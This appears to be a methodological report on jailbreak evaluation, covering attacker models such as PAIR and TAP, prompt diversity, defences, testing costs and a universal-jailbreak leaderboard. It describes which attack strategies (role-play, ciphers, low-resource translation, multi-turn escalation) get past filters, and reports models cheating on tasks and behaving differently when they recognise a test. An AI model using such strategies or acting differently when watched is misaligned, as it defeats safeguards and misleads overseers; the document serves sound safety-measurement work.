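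Regular upgrades keep the attacker strong, but they require extra runs and let some error accumulate. Suppose a lab upgrades at every release and links each pair of neighbouring targets through one shared attacker. If each link has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the total change over four links has a standard deviation of 13 points (6.5 × √4). Running a pinned attacker on every release avoids this accumulation because the lab can compare the first and last targets directly.

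Using several attackers also makes the score less dependent on any one of them. Hagendorff and colleagues' four attackers together got the top harm score on 68 of 70 requests (97%). Without DeepSeek-R1, the combined figure would still be at least 87%, because Grok 3 Mini reached that alone.

A lab that tests every release would probably do best to use both a pinned open attacker and the strongest attacker it can get. The pinned attacker shows the trend as long as its scores stay well above zero. The stronger one gives a better idea of the current risk, and the lab can replace it at planned intervals, with an overlap run each time. The pinned attacker also needs replacing as its ASR approaches zero, while it still succeeds often enough for an overlap run to measure the difference.

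## Diversity and coverage of the two kinds of prompt

An attacker's score covers only the kinds of prompt it wrote, however strong the attacker is. Prompts can differ in wording, strategy and topic. For example, a request for fake restaurant reviews can be presented as part of a film script or as part of a novel. These two prompts differ in wording but share a strategy, the fictional frame. Putting the same request in a cipher changes the strategy. Requesting a forged prescription as part of a film script keeps the fictional frame but changes the topic.

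The seed requests fix the topics, so an attacker model that rewrites 50 requests covers no more topics than a template applied to the same 50. It may cover fewer if it refuses some requests or strays from them. A long list of requests can also cover less than its length suggests. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *JailbreakRadar* that AdvBench, a widely used list of about 500 requests, contains 24 about bombs. They also sorted a random 100 of its requests by topic and found that 27 concerned illegal activities and only one politics.

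### What the usual measures miss

The simplest measures of variety count shared n-grams, which are runs of n words. One of them, Self-BLEU, scores each prompt by how many of its n-grams also appear in the other prompts of the set, so a low average means varied wording. "Write five fake reviews of a restaurant" and "compose several bogus testimonials for a diner" ask for the same thing but share only the word "a", so they score as very different. Changing "write" to "spot" makes the first request harmless but keeps six of its seven words, so the two versions score as similar.

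Embedding distance, the kind of measure Kim and colleagues used, handles paraphrases better. Testers usually compare the lists of numbers for two prompts by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A value near 1 means the model represents the two texts similarly. However, the measure reflects both topic and strategy. Two unrelated requests in the same wrapper can look similar if the wrapper is long, or like different attacks if it is short. The measure is also unreliable for ciphers, whose meaning the embedding model may not capture. The wider spread that Kim and colleagues found for embedded templates is therefore weak evidence of how many strategies those templates contained.

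Counting distinct strategies comes closer to what testers want to know, but the count depends on how finely they divide the strategies. The MLCommons taxonomy, for instance, could give a maximum of eight or 17 for the same prompts. A plain count also ignores balance. Ecologists have the same problem when one species dominates a forest, and one of their solutions is an effective number,

1 / Σ pᵢ²,

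where pᵢ is the share of prompts that use strategy i. Four equally common strategies give 4, but if one of the four accounts for 97% of the prompts and the others for 1% each, the result is 1.06.

PAIR uses three strategies, but role-play dominated its successes on Vicuna-13B so heavily that the effective number of strategies among them is only about 1.15. That figure reflects where Vicuna-13B was weak. Measuring the diversity of what the test tried requires counting all the attempts, including the failures.

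### Whether model-written prompts are more varied

An attacker model can reword a prompt endlessly without trying many strategies. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several attackers and found large differences in how varied their prompts were. It combined n-gram overlap and embedding similarity into one diversity score, with higher scores meaning more variety. The table shows the results averaged over eight targets.

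| Attack | How it makes prompts | Diversity | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | Trained model writes an addition to the request | 0.44 | 23% |
| AutoDAN (four open targets only) | Evolutionary search from a human-written prompt | 0.51 | 55% |
| ArrAttack | Trained model rewrites the request | 0.66 | 46% |
| PAIR | Attacker model revises after each response | 0.75 | 42% |
| TAP | Attacker model with branching | 0.78 | 46% |
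| Jailbreak-R1-Zero | Model trained with a reward for diversity | 0.86 | 56% |
| GPO | Attacker trained against a defender | 0.88 | 44% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Attacker model collects strategies as it goes | 0.92 | 52% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | As R1-Zero, after training on varied examples | 0.98 | 65% |

Language models write or rewrite the prompts in all nine attacks, yet the diversity scores range from 0.44 to 0.98. A high ASR doesn't guarantee diversity either, since ArrAttack and TAP both succeeded 46% of the time but had quite different scores. The comparison includes no plain human-written templates, so it doesn't measure how much attacker models improve on them.

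Guo and colleagues attribute the limited variety of PAIR and TAP attacks to the two methods' predefined strategies. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its output, tend to "repeatedly give almost the same successful attacks" once they find a prompt that works, because each copy earns the same reward as the original.

Jailbreak-R1's training directly rewards the attacker model for writing prompts that differ from one another. In the first round of reinforcement learning, the attacker writes six prompts for each request. A classifier checks whether each prompt still makes that request, and each one that passes earns one point, plus a bonus that grows the more it differs from the others. Without the check, the attacker could earn the bonus by changing the subject. In the final round, a prompt earns the point and the bonus only if it succeeds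 against the target model.

The results fit the view that attack models need a separate reward for diversity, but they don't prove it, because Guo and colleagues tested no version that lacked only the diversity bonus. Jailbreak-R1-Zero had the bonus and still scored 0.11 lower on diversity than the full version. It skipped the initial training on 2,000 example attacks, which the team chose to be as different from one another as possible. Diversity also generally fell during training as the success rate rose, even with the bonus.

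A high score like the 0.98 was also to be expected, because the training rewarded the same two kinds of dissimilarity that the final score measures. The score may reflect new phrasing more than new strategies. A better sign of useful variety is that Jailbreak-R1's ASR kept rising over 20 attempts per request while the other attacks' ASRs levelled off. Guo and colleagues attribute this difference to the other attacks' failure to produce new prompts in later rounds.

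### How many independent prompts a test contains

Similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together, so a large set can contain much less information than its size suggests. Suppose a lab applies k templates to m requests each, giving n = km prompts. Let σ² be the variance of one result and ρ the correlation between two results from the same template, and treat results from different templates as independent. The sum of one template's results then has variance

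mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²,

where the second term comes from the pairs of results that share the template. Adding up k templates and dividing by n² gives the variance of the ASR:

Var(ASR) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With independent prompts it would be just σ²/n. The test is therefore as informative as a smaller one with this many independent prompts, known as the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

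For 20 templates with 50 requests each and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000 / 10.8, or about 93. At an ASR of 40%, the standard deviation is 5.1 points, when 1,000 independent prompts would give 1.5. More requests hardly help, but more templates do:

| Templates | Requests per template | Prompts | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 99 |
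| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

By the same formula, Kim and colleagues' 440 prompts, made from 20 templates and 22 requests, would be equivalent to about 85 prompts, just below the figure for the 1,000 prompts in the first row.

At an average ASR of 40%, a correlation of 0.2 means that individual templates' success rates have a standard deviation of about 22 points. The success rates of the attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* probably vary more than that, so a correlation of 0.2 is not extreme.

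The figure of 93 applies to claims about templates in general, and only if the 20 are a fair sample of them. A lab that wants to know how a target handles these particular 20 templates can ignore the correlation within them. If all 20 templates use the same 50 requests, results for the same request will also tend to agree. If that correlation is also 0.2, the effective sample size for a claim about templates and requests in general drops to 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2 + 19 × 0.2), or about 68.

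Model-generated prompts can also share a few strategies, even when every prompt is worded differently. If 1,000 unique prompts divide evenly among three strategies, and results within a strategy correlate at 0.2, they provide only about as much evidence about strategies in general as 15 independent prompts. A lab can estimate the correlation by labelling each prompt with its strategy and comparing success rates across strategies, although three strategies are too few for a good estimate.

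### JailbreakRadar: which attacks get past defences

*JailbreakRadar* offers a more practical test of variety, because a filter that detects one prompt will often detect others like it. Chu and colleagues ran 17 attacks on nine models with 160 requests, ten for each of 16 topics drawn from five companies' usage policies. Attacks that use a model to revise their prompts could make up to 50 revisions per request. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses and counted an attack as successful only if the response met all three criteria. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three human raters on 94.84% of 640 responses.

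Chu and colleagues then added eight defences, separately and then together. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that screens prompts for signs of an attack, was the most effective against human-written templates. The table shows the average ASR for nine of the attacks.

| Attack | How it makes prompts | No defence | Prompt-Guard | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Human-written template | 62% | 0% | 0% |
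| LAA | Template refined by random search | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Evolutionary search from a human-written prompt | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | Repeated changes to human-written templates | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | Search for a suffix using the model's internals | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| COLD | Search for fluent text using the model's internals | 45% | 39% | 17% |
| PAIR | Attacker model | 64% | 56% | 16% |
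| TAP | Attacker model with branching | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | Harmless-seeming synonyms | 63% | 57% | 36% |

(AutoDAN, GCG and COLD need access to the model's internals, so their averages cover only the five models that Chu and colleagues ran themselves.)

Chu and colleagues conclude that attacks which start from human-written jailbreaks produce similar prompts that are easy to detect, while PAIR and TAP write more natural and varied ones. The starting point seems to matter more than whether a model writes the text. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz also use language models to change their prompts, but they start from human-written jailbreaks, and both fell to 0%. DrAttack, which disguises the request and does not start from a human-written jailbreak, did best.

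But the reason may be familiarity rather than similarity. The human-written jailbreaks were public and popular, and a classifier whose training data included them could recognise prompts derived from them, however varied those prompts were. A team could check this by testing the classifier on two equally varied sets of prompts, one derived from public templates and the other from unpublished ones.

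The choice of requests is a bigger problem. These are the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized as often harmless. One of the adult-content requests, for example, is about how paid adult websites structure their subscriptions. Many of the political requests are phrased as questions about whether the model can do something, so a willing but generic reply may count as a success.

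The scores without any attack support the objection. In six of the 16 topics, including adult content, political activities and the disclosure of AI use, between 78% and 94% of plain requests succeeded, and the average attack lowered the success rate. For illegal activities, by contrast, attacks raised that rate from 3% to 42%. Only about ten of the topics therefore give a meaningful test of whether an attack can overcome a refusal.

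This weakens the result for PAIR and TAP. Their success rates of 16% and 19% under all eight defences correspond to about 26 and 30 of the 160 requests. The six permissive topics contain 60 requests, so they could account for all of those successes. The defences clearly failed to recognise some of the prompts, but the averages don't show how often the responses were harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues also found that a high ASR can be reached without varied prompts. They sent each of the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a very high temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests produced at least one successful response. The best attack in *JailbreakRadar*, LAA, reached 88% on the same model, although the two teams used different judges.

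Topics are also difficult to compare, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty across topics. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder. The best strategy can also change with the topic. On Llama 3.1, LAA had the highest overall ASR, but it scored 0% on terrorist content, where translating requests into Zulu scored 40%. Chu and colleagues suggest that LAA failed because it leaves the original request visible, so safeguards can react to particular English phrases. These figures are uncertain, with only ten requests per topic, but a test that uses one strategy for every topic could miss weaknesses that another strategy would expose.

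### When fixed and adaptive tests disagree

In 2024, Li and colleagues found that people could use conversations of several turns to get past defences that stopped automated single-prompt attacks. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar gap in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025), where fixed attacks often had almost no success against 12 defences but adaptive attacks beat most of them over 90% of the time.

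A fixed test can also rank models differently from an adaptive one. In May 2026, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 closed models for Cisco, a vendor of networking and AI security products. Each model received 2,006 stored prompts, one at a time, and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the responses. The results for nine of the models were:

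| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast (without reasoning) had nearly the same attack success rate (ASR) on single prompts, but in conversations Nova 2 Lite had the lowest ASR of all 15 models and Grok the highest. Testing only single prompts would not have revealed this difference.

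The margins of error are wider than reported because Conley and Chang treat all the attacks as independent, even though each conversation contains about 4.8 of them. If results within a conversation correlate at 0.5, the 466 attacks on a model provide only as much information as about 161 independent ones. For GPT-5.4, the 95% margin would then grow from ±3.9 to ±6.7 points. Margins that wide would make the order of the eight models with multi-turn rates between 8% and 16% uncertain, but they would not explain the gap between Nova 2 Lite and Grok.

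The cause of the change in ranking is harder to identify because the tests differ in more than the number of turns. Cisco's team chose the single-turn prompts partly for their high success rates, and the two tests use different topic categories. Some models may have done worse in conversations because of the topics, or because the attacker could try again.

Conley and Chang also don't say what wrote the multi-turn prompts. Cisco's announcement, which also promotes its security product, describes the report as an extension of *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. In that study of eight open models, Chang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the attacks and judge the responses. They gave it 96 harmful goals and five strategies for each, such as role-play and gradual escalation, for a total of 480 combinations. The 2026 test has five main strategies of the same kinds and nearly the same number of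 attacks per model, so it probably used a similar setup, perhaps with the same attacker.

If GPT-3.5 Turbo did write the prompts, the strongest models' low multi-turn scores may reflect the attacker's limited ability more than the models' safety. An attacker so much less capable than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.5 would rarely succeed against them, according to Panfilov and colleagues' curve. A stronger attacker might raise these models' scores and change the ranking again.

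The five strategies may also differ less than their names suggest. Their success rates, averaged over the 15 models, ranged only from 20% to 30%, while the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 points within each strategy. Strategies with similar averages can still expose different weaknesses, so Conley and Chang sensibly recommend publishing a score for each one. But if one attacker model wrote all the conversations, all five strategies may share its patterns, and a second attacker model might add more coverage than a sixth strategy.

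## Cost and the number of attempts

Each template, strategy or attacker model that a lab adds for coverage requires more calls to paid models, which raises the cost. The number of attempts on each request also affects the score.

### Counting the calls

A fixed suite with n seed requests, T templates and R responses to each prompt needs n × T × R calls to the target and the same number to the judge. With 100 requests, 20 templates and one response per prompt, that is 2,000 calls to the target and 2,000 to the judge. A rephrasing converter that calls a model adds one attacker call for every new prompt.

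By default, PAIR runs 30 streams of three rounds, which allows 90 attempts per request. Every attempt takes one call to each of the attacker, the target and the judge, so a test of 100 requests can need 27,000 calls.

For TAP, Mehrotra and colleagues give a ceiling of 400 prompts per request, but ten rounds cannot quite reach it, because the search starts from a single branch. The first round produces 4 prompts, the second 16 and the other eight 40 each:

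4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340.

Each prompt can take four calls: one to generate it, one for the evaluator to check its topic, one for the target to respond, and one for the evaluator to score the response. At up to 340 prompts per request, 100 requests can take up to 136,000 calls. By the same calculation, PyRIT's smaller default search generates at most 24 prompts per request, about a fourteenth as many.

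### The price of a 100-request test

This example assumes that the target is Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For the attacker and judge, it uses OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Sol, which are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Sol may refuse to write attacks, so its price is a stand-in for that of a more willing model. A token is about 0.75 English words, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The token counts below are assumptions that a lab can replace with its own.

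| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, including instructions and history | 2,500 | 300 | $0.0080 |
| Topic check (TAP only) | 500 | 50 | $0.0015 |
| Target | 300 | 500 | $0.0224 |
| Judge | 1,000 | 50 | $0.0025 |

| Test of 100 requests | Prompts | Calls per prompt | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed template | 100 | 2 | $2.49 |
| Rephrasing converter, one prompt per request | 100 | 3 | $3.29 |
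| 20 fixed templates | 2,000 | 2 | $49.80 |
| PAIR, upper limit | 9,000 | 3 | $296 |
| TAP, upper limit | 34,000 | 4 | $1,170 |

The target model accounts for about two-thirds of the PAIR and TAP prices, mostly through its output. Chao and colleagues cut responses off at 150 tokens. Doing the same here would bring PAIR's limit below $170, but response length can change the ASR. A target that reasons at length before it responds would cost more, since providers usually bill the reasoning as output. Fable 5.2's safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity requests to less capable Opus models, so a lab testing it has to log which model responded.

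Discounts favour fixed prompts because a whole suite can go out as one batch. Anthropic takes 50% off for prompts sent in batches, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists reductions of 30% or 40% on some models for requests that can wait two or eight hours. PAIR would need three successive batches and TAP ten, and the lab would pay for every prompt in a batch even if the first one succeeded. PAIR does benefit from lower rates for repeated text, because the attacker model reads the same instructions every time. If 2,000 of its 2,500 input tokens repeat, OpenAI's cached rate reduces the $296 cost by about $32.

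### What early stopping saves

PAIR and TAP stop at the first success, so they rarely reach their limits on a weak target. Chao and colleagues report the average number of attempts for successful requests only. The table also includes failed requests, assuming that each one used all 90 attempts, and gives the resulting cost at the rates above.

| PAIR's target | ASR | Attempts per successful request | Attempts per request, with failures | Attempts spent for each success | Price of 100 requests |
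|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 19.6 | 22 | $64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 23.7 | 58.2 | 121 | $191 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 87.7 | 2,924 | $289 |

Claude Instant took about 24 times as many attempts per success as GPT-4 Turbo, although it appears to need fewer if only successful runs are counted. Early stopping saves fewer attempts on safer models, so a lab testing one should budget for the maximum number of attempts.

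An average of 10.0 also means that counting stopped at the first success. Thirty streams running in parallel would send 30 prompts before any verdict came back. To get the full saving, a lab has to run the streams one after another, which takes longer.

Mehrotra and colleagues include failures in their averages. TAP made an average of 22.5 target calls per request on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 55.4 without the topic check. Whether the check saves money depends on the prices, because every deleted prompt has already used an attacker call and an evaluator call. Here a check costs about a fifteenth as much as a target call, so it easily saves more than it costs. It might not if an expensive evaluator screened prompts for a small target on the lab's own machines.

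A lab using fixed templates can also stop early by dropping a request as soon as one template succeeds on it, but it then can't measure each template's success rate. In its post *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, Promptfoo, a company that makes red-teaming software, recommends reporting the median and 95th percentile of attempts needed for a success, along with the cost of each success.

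### Staff time

For fixed templates, labor usually costs far more than model calls. If a writer earning $100 an hour spends two hours on each of 20 templates, the writing costs $4,000, about 80 times the price of running them once. Spread over ten releases, that would be $400 per release, provided the templates kept working.

Fixed attack templates may stop working once providers patch them. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) mostly adapted published attacks rather than copying them, because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording. Replacing a template also gets harder as safeguards improve. In UK AI Security Institute tests described in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. At $100 an hour, the cost of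 one working jailbreak would have risen from $17 to $700.

An attacker model does much of the writing, but people still have to maintain its instructions and read enough of its prompts to catch refusals and empty attacks. Both kinds of test also carry the cost of checking the judge. Timm and colleagues collected 720 human labels to do this. At three minutes per label, that would be 36 hours of work, or $3,600 at $100 an hour.

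### How the attempt budget changes a score

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 60% | 98% |
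| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% | nearly 100% |

An attack that works once in a hundred tries can score 1% or 98%, depending on how many attempts the test allows. Both figures are correct, but 1% is closer to the risk from someone who tries once, and 98% to the risk from someone who uses a script to repeat the attack for several hours.

A paper's best-of-K rate can be turned back into a rate per attempt, and Promptfoo gives the formula:

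p = 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K).

PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo within 90 attempts, which implies a success rate of 0.7% per attempt if all requests are equally hard. If instead 48 of 100 requests always succeeded at the first attempt and the other 52 never did, the one-shot rate would be 48%, the same as the best-of-90 rate. The real average could lie anywhere between 0.7% and 48%, and finding it requires a log of the individual attempts. Predicting a best-of-20 rate from a one-shot rate has the same problem. A one-shot rate of 20% implies a best-of-20 rate of 99% if every request succeeds a fifth of the time, but only 20% if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do.

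A comparison that looks careful can still give methods unequal budgets. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, PAIR failed on every request to Llama 2 after an average of 60.0 calls, which suggests a limit of 60 attempts rather than the 90 in the later version of the PAIR paper. TAP averaged 116.2 calls on Claude 3 Opus, so its lead over PAIR on that model is partly due to extra attempts. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP outperformed PAIR with fewer calls (22.5 against 47.1), which is much better evidence for the method.

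### Plain resampling as a baseline

The comparison of 89% with 31% that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comes from Huang and colleagues' study of Llama 2 13B. Their method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings for sampling the target's words. It generates eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model selects the one most likely to count as harmful. The judge evaluates only that response, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that letting the judge choose from all the responses made only a modest difference, so the 89% is in effect a best-of-392 rate.

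The rival method, GCG, refined a string of added text over 500 steps, and the judge then evaluated a single response to the final version. A fairer comparison would have tested 392 of the 500 versions and counted a success with any of them.

Huang and colleagues concluded that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. But in Chouldechova and colleagues' own runs, the best-of-49 success rate rose with temperature even where the one-shot rate hardly changed. Most of the gain came from repeated attempts at settings that make the responses vary.

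The same check also weakens the case for more elaborate attacks. Submitting each *JailbreakRadar* request to Llama 2 7B 50 times without an attack had a success rate of 83%, compared with 88% for the best of the 17 attacks and less than 60% for most of the others. Different judges scored the two sets of results, but Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses. However, many of the requests were mild.

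Resampling does much worse on clearly harmful requests to recent models. Timm and colleagues sent 360 plain requests about weapons and cyberattacks to four models, ten times each, and counted a request if any of the ten responses gave real help. Grok 4.5 helped with 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. A filter stopped every request to Fable 5 before the model generated anything, so resampling, which relies on randomness in a model's responses, could do little.

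Even so, an expensive attacker should have to beat resampling on the same budget, in money as well as in calls, because otherwise its score may reflect only the number of tries. At the prices above, PAIR's 90 attempts cost as much as about 119 plain ones, and TAP's 340 as much as about 470. If PAIR's best-of-90 rate is no higher than the best-of-119 rate for plain requests, the attacker model has added cost without improving on resampling. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a harder baseline.

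### FAR.AI's price of a reliable break

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, reports the cost of a successful attack. An attack counts as successful only if it is a universal jailbreak, meaning that it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. One lucky response is not enough to meet this threshold, although it can decide a best-of-K score. The leaderboard covers five domains, with 72 requests each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

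Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, such as personas and encodings, which combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All are fixed prompts that do not change in response to the target, apart from some scripted follow-up messages. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and continued only if at least four succeeded. The first stage took 240,000 prompts for the four models, whereas a full run would have taken 2.16 million.

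The report gives two prices. The simpler one divides the money spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The other estimates what an attacker would spend to find a first one by testing combinations in random order:

cost = price per call × calls per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates.

The attacker in this model screens each combination on eight requests and tests those that pass on another 95. The total of 103 is enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. If a tenth of the combinations pass the screen, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 calls per combination.

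| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Average spend per random find | Estimated cost of a first find, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206, none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581, none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | above $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | above $14,200 in every domain |

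The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be an artifact of the method, but the individual prices need more care. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. That figure appears to be an average spend, and by the estimated cost of a first find, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, at $206. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report counts any attack that is universal in at least one domain, and it reports no universal attack for Grok 4.5 in biology.

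The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound based on finding nothing, not a measured price. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker who searches this way will probably have to spend at least that much. The figure is the same for all four models wherever the search found nothing, even though their token prices differ, so it can't be used to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The judge's errors make the 75% standard stricter than it looks. In the human-labelled sample, the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to have an expected score of 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would score 67% on average. This may partly explain why random search found nothing in biology for Grok and Gemini. Stronger safeguards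 probably also contributed, since filters blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests to both models.

### How the price would move

The estimated cost of a break is proportional to the price per call, so a model looks less secure when its provider charges less. Anthropic cut its rates by 20% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. With the same safeguards and token use, the estimate would also fall by 20%.

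An attacker can also lower the cost by using the eight-request screen instead of running the full test on every combination. For Grok 4.5, the attacker would pay a median of $164 across the domains with the screen and $925 without it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are $393 and $3,300. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so it is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

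Skill matters more. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker with that skill would need only one or two candidates, although confirming that one works would still take about 103 calls. The saving counts only calls, not the expert's time. One hour at $100 would cost more than the $58 per find for random search on Grok.

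For the two strongest models, the larger uncertainty comes from the attacks the test left out. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adapt to the target's responses because running them on every request would have cost too much. They note that these methods can work where fixed attacks stop making progress. The tests that Davies described in December 2025 broke every system the institute tried. Seven hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour is $700, a twentieth of $14,200. The two figures don't conflict, because those tests used earlier models and a different standard of success. But $14,200 is a lower limit for only one kind of search, and it could be well above what a skilled, adaptive attacker would pay.

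## Comparing scores across successive model releases

Stored prompts cost little to rerun, so a lab tracking a model over time will naturally use the same ones on each new release. If fewer prompts succeed, the new release is not necessarily safer in general, because the developer may have trained it on those prompts or added a filter for them. The model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

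### Prompts that the developer already knows

Public prompts can easily end up in training data. *JailbreakBench* even encourages this by offering its stored prompts as a starting set for training models to resist jailbreaks. Within two months of the first version, Google's Gemini 1.5 team was using the benchmark's materials. Developers therefore know about these prompts, though that doesn't prove that any particular model trained on them.

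Training a model to refuse a widely copied public jailbreak template makes it safer against people who copy that template, so this training is not cheating in the way that training on exam answers would be. The resulting lower score is not evidence about other attacks.

The evidence that developers patch known attacks is mostly indirect. For instance, when GCG's published prompts lost most of their effect on OpenAI's models, outsiders could only guess whether the cause was a filter, new training or an unrelated update.

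*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) tested old and newly generated prompts on the same ten models. Plain requests succeeded 18.4% of the time. DAN templates, a well-known family of role-play prompts dating from 2023 or earlier, raised this only to 27.4%. New prompts generated with four automated attacks averaged between 48.6% and 69.9%. These results are consistent with old templates becoming less effective over time, but the new prompts use different methods, and the DAN templates may have been weaker from the start. WildJailbreak prompts, which were also public, still succeeded 63.2% of the time, so publication alone doesn't seem to make prompts ineffective.

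A cleaner test would take an old template, write new variants that use the same trick in other words, and run both on a model from before the template became public and on a recent one. The results might look like this:

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published template | 50% | 10% | −40 points |
| New variants | 45% | 30% | −15 points |

In this example, the newer model is much better at resisting the published wording but only somewhat better at resisting the trick itself. A lab that had only the first row would overstate the general improvement by 25 points.

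A prompt set can also stop being useful, even if no one has seen it, when its success rate gets close to 0% or 100%. If none of 100 independent requests succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because a 3% rate would give no successes about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). A later release can't score below zero, so the set can't show further improvement. Likewise, a set that already succeeds nearly every time can't show that a release has become worse.

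### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a jailbreak and refuses is doing what its developer wants, and it will probably refuse the same prompt from a real user. But if the model refuses only because it thinks somebody is testing it, its score is better than its behaviour in ordinary use. A famous template could trigger both kinds of recognition, and the refusal looks the same either way. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) warn in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written, synthetic and adversarial prompts can all be recognisable as tests.

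Comparisons between releases can be distorted if one model reacts more strongly than the other to being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post from November (peralice, 2026), reported how often two releases of Anthropic's Claude Fable cheated on a task designed to tempt them to. Some runs included an extra line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

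| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | −23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | −46 points |

One sentence in the prompt doubled the apparent improvement. The typical effect may be smaller, because the result comes from a single line that peralice picked as the most telling of several. The post describes the work as very tentative.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Stating an objective for the test did make a significant difference, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective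 was right or wrong. That may explain why the line in the Fable experiment had such an effect, since it named agent behaviour as what was being measured.

Models don't always show more awareness of tests with each release either. According to the news site Forkast, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated in 16% of samples that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But a model can recognise a test without stating it, so the lower figure may not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests.

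OpenAI writes in a post on situational awareness that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, discusses this awareness in its account of fixed tests. The company combines those tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing.

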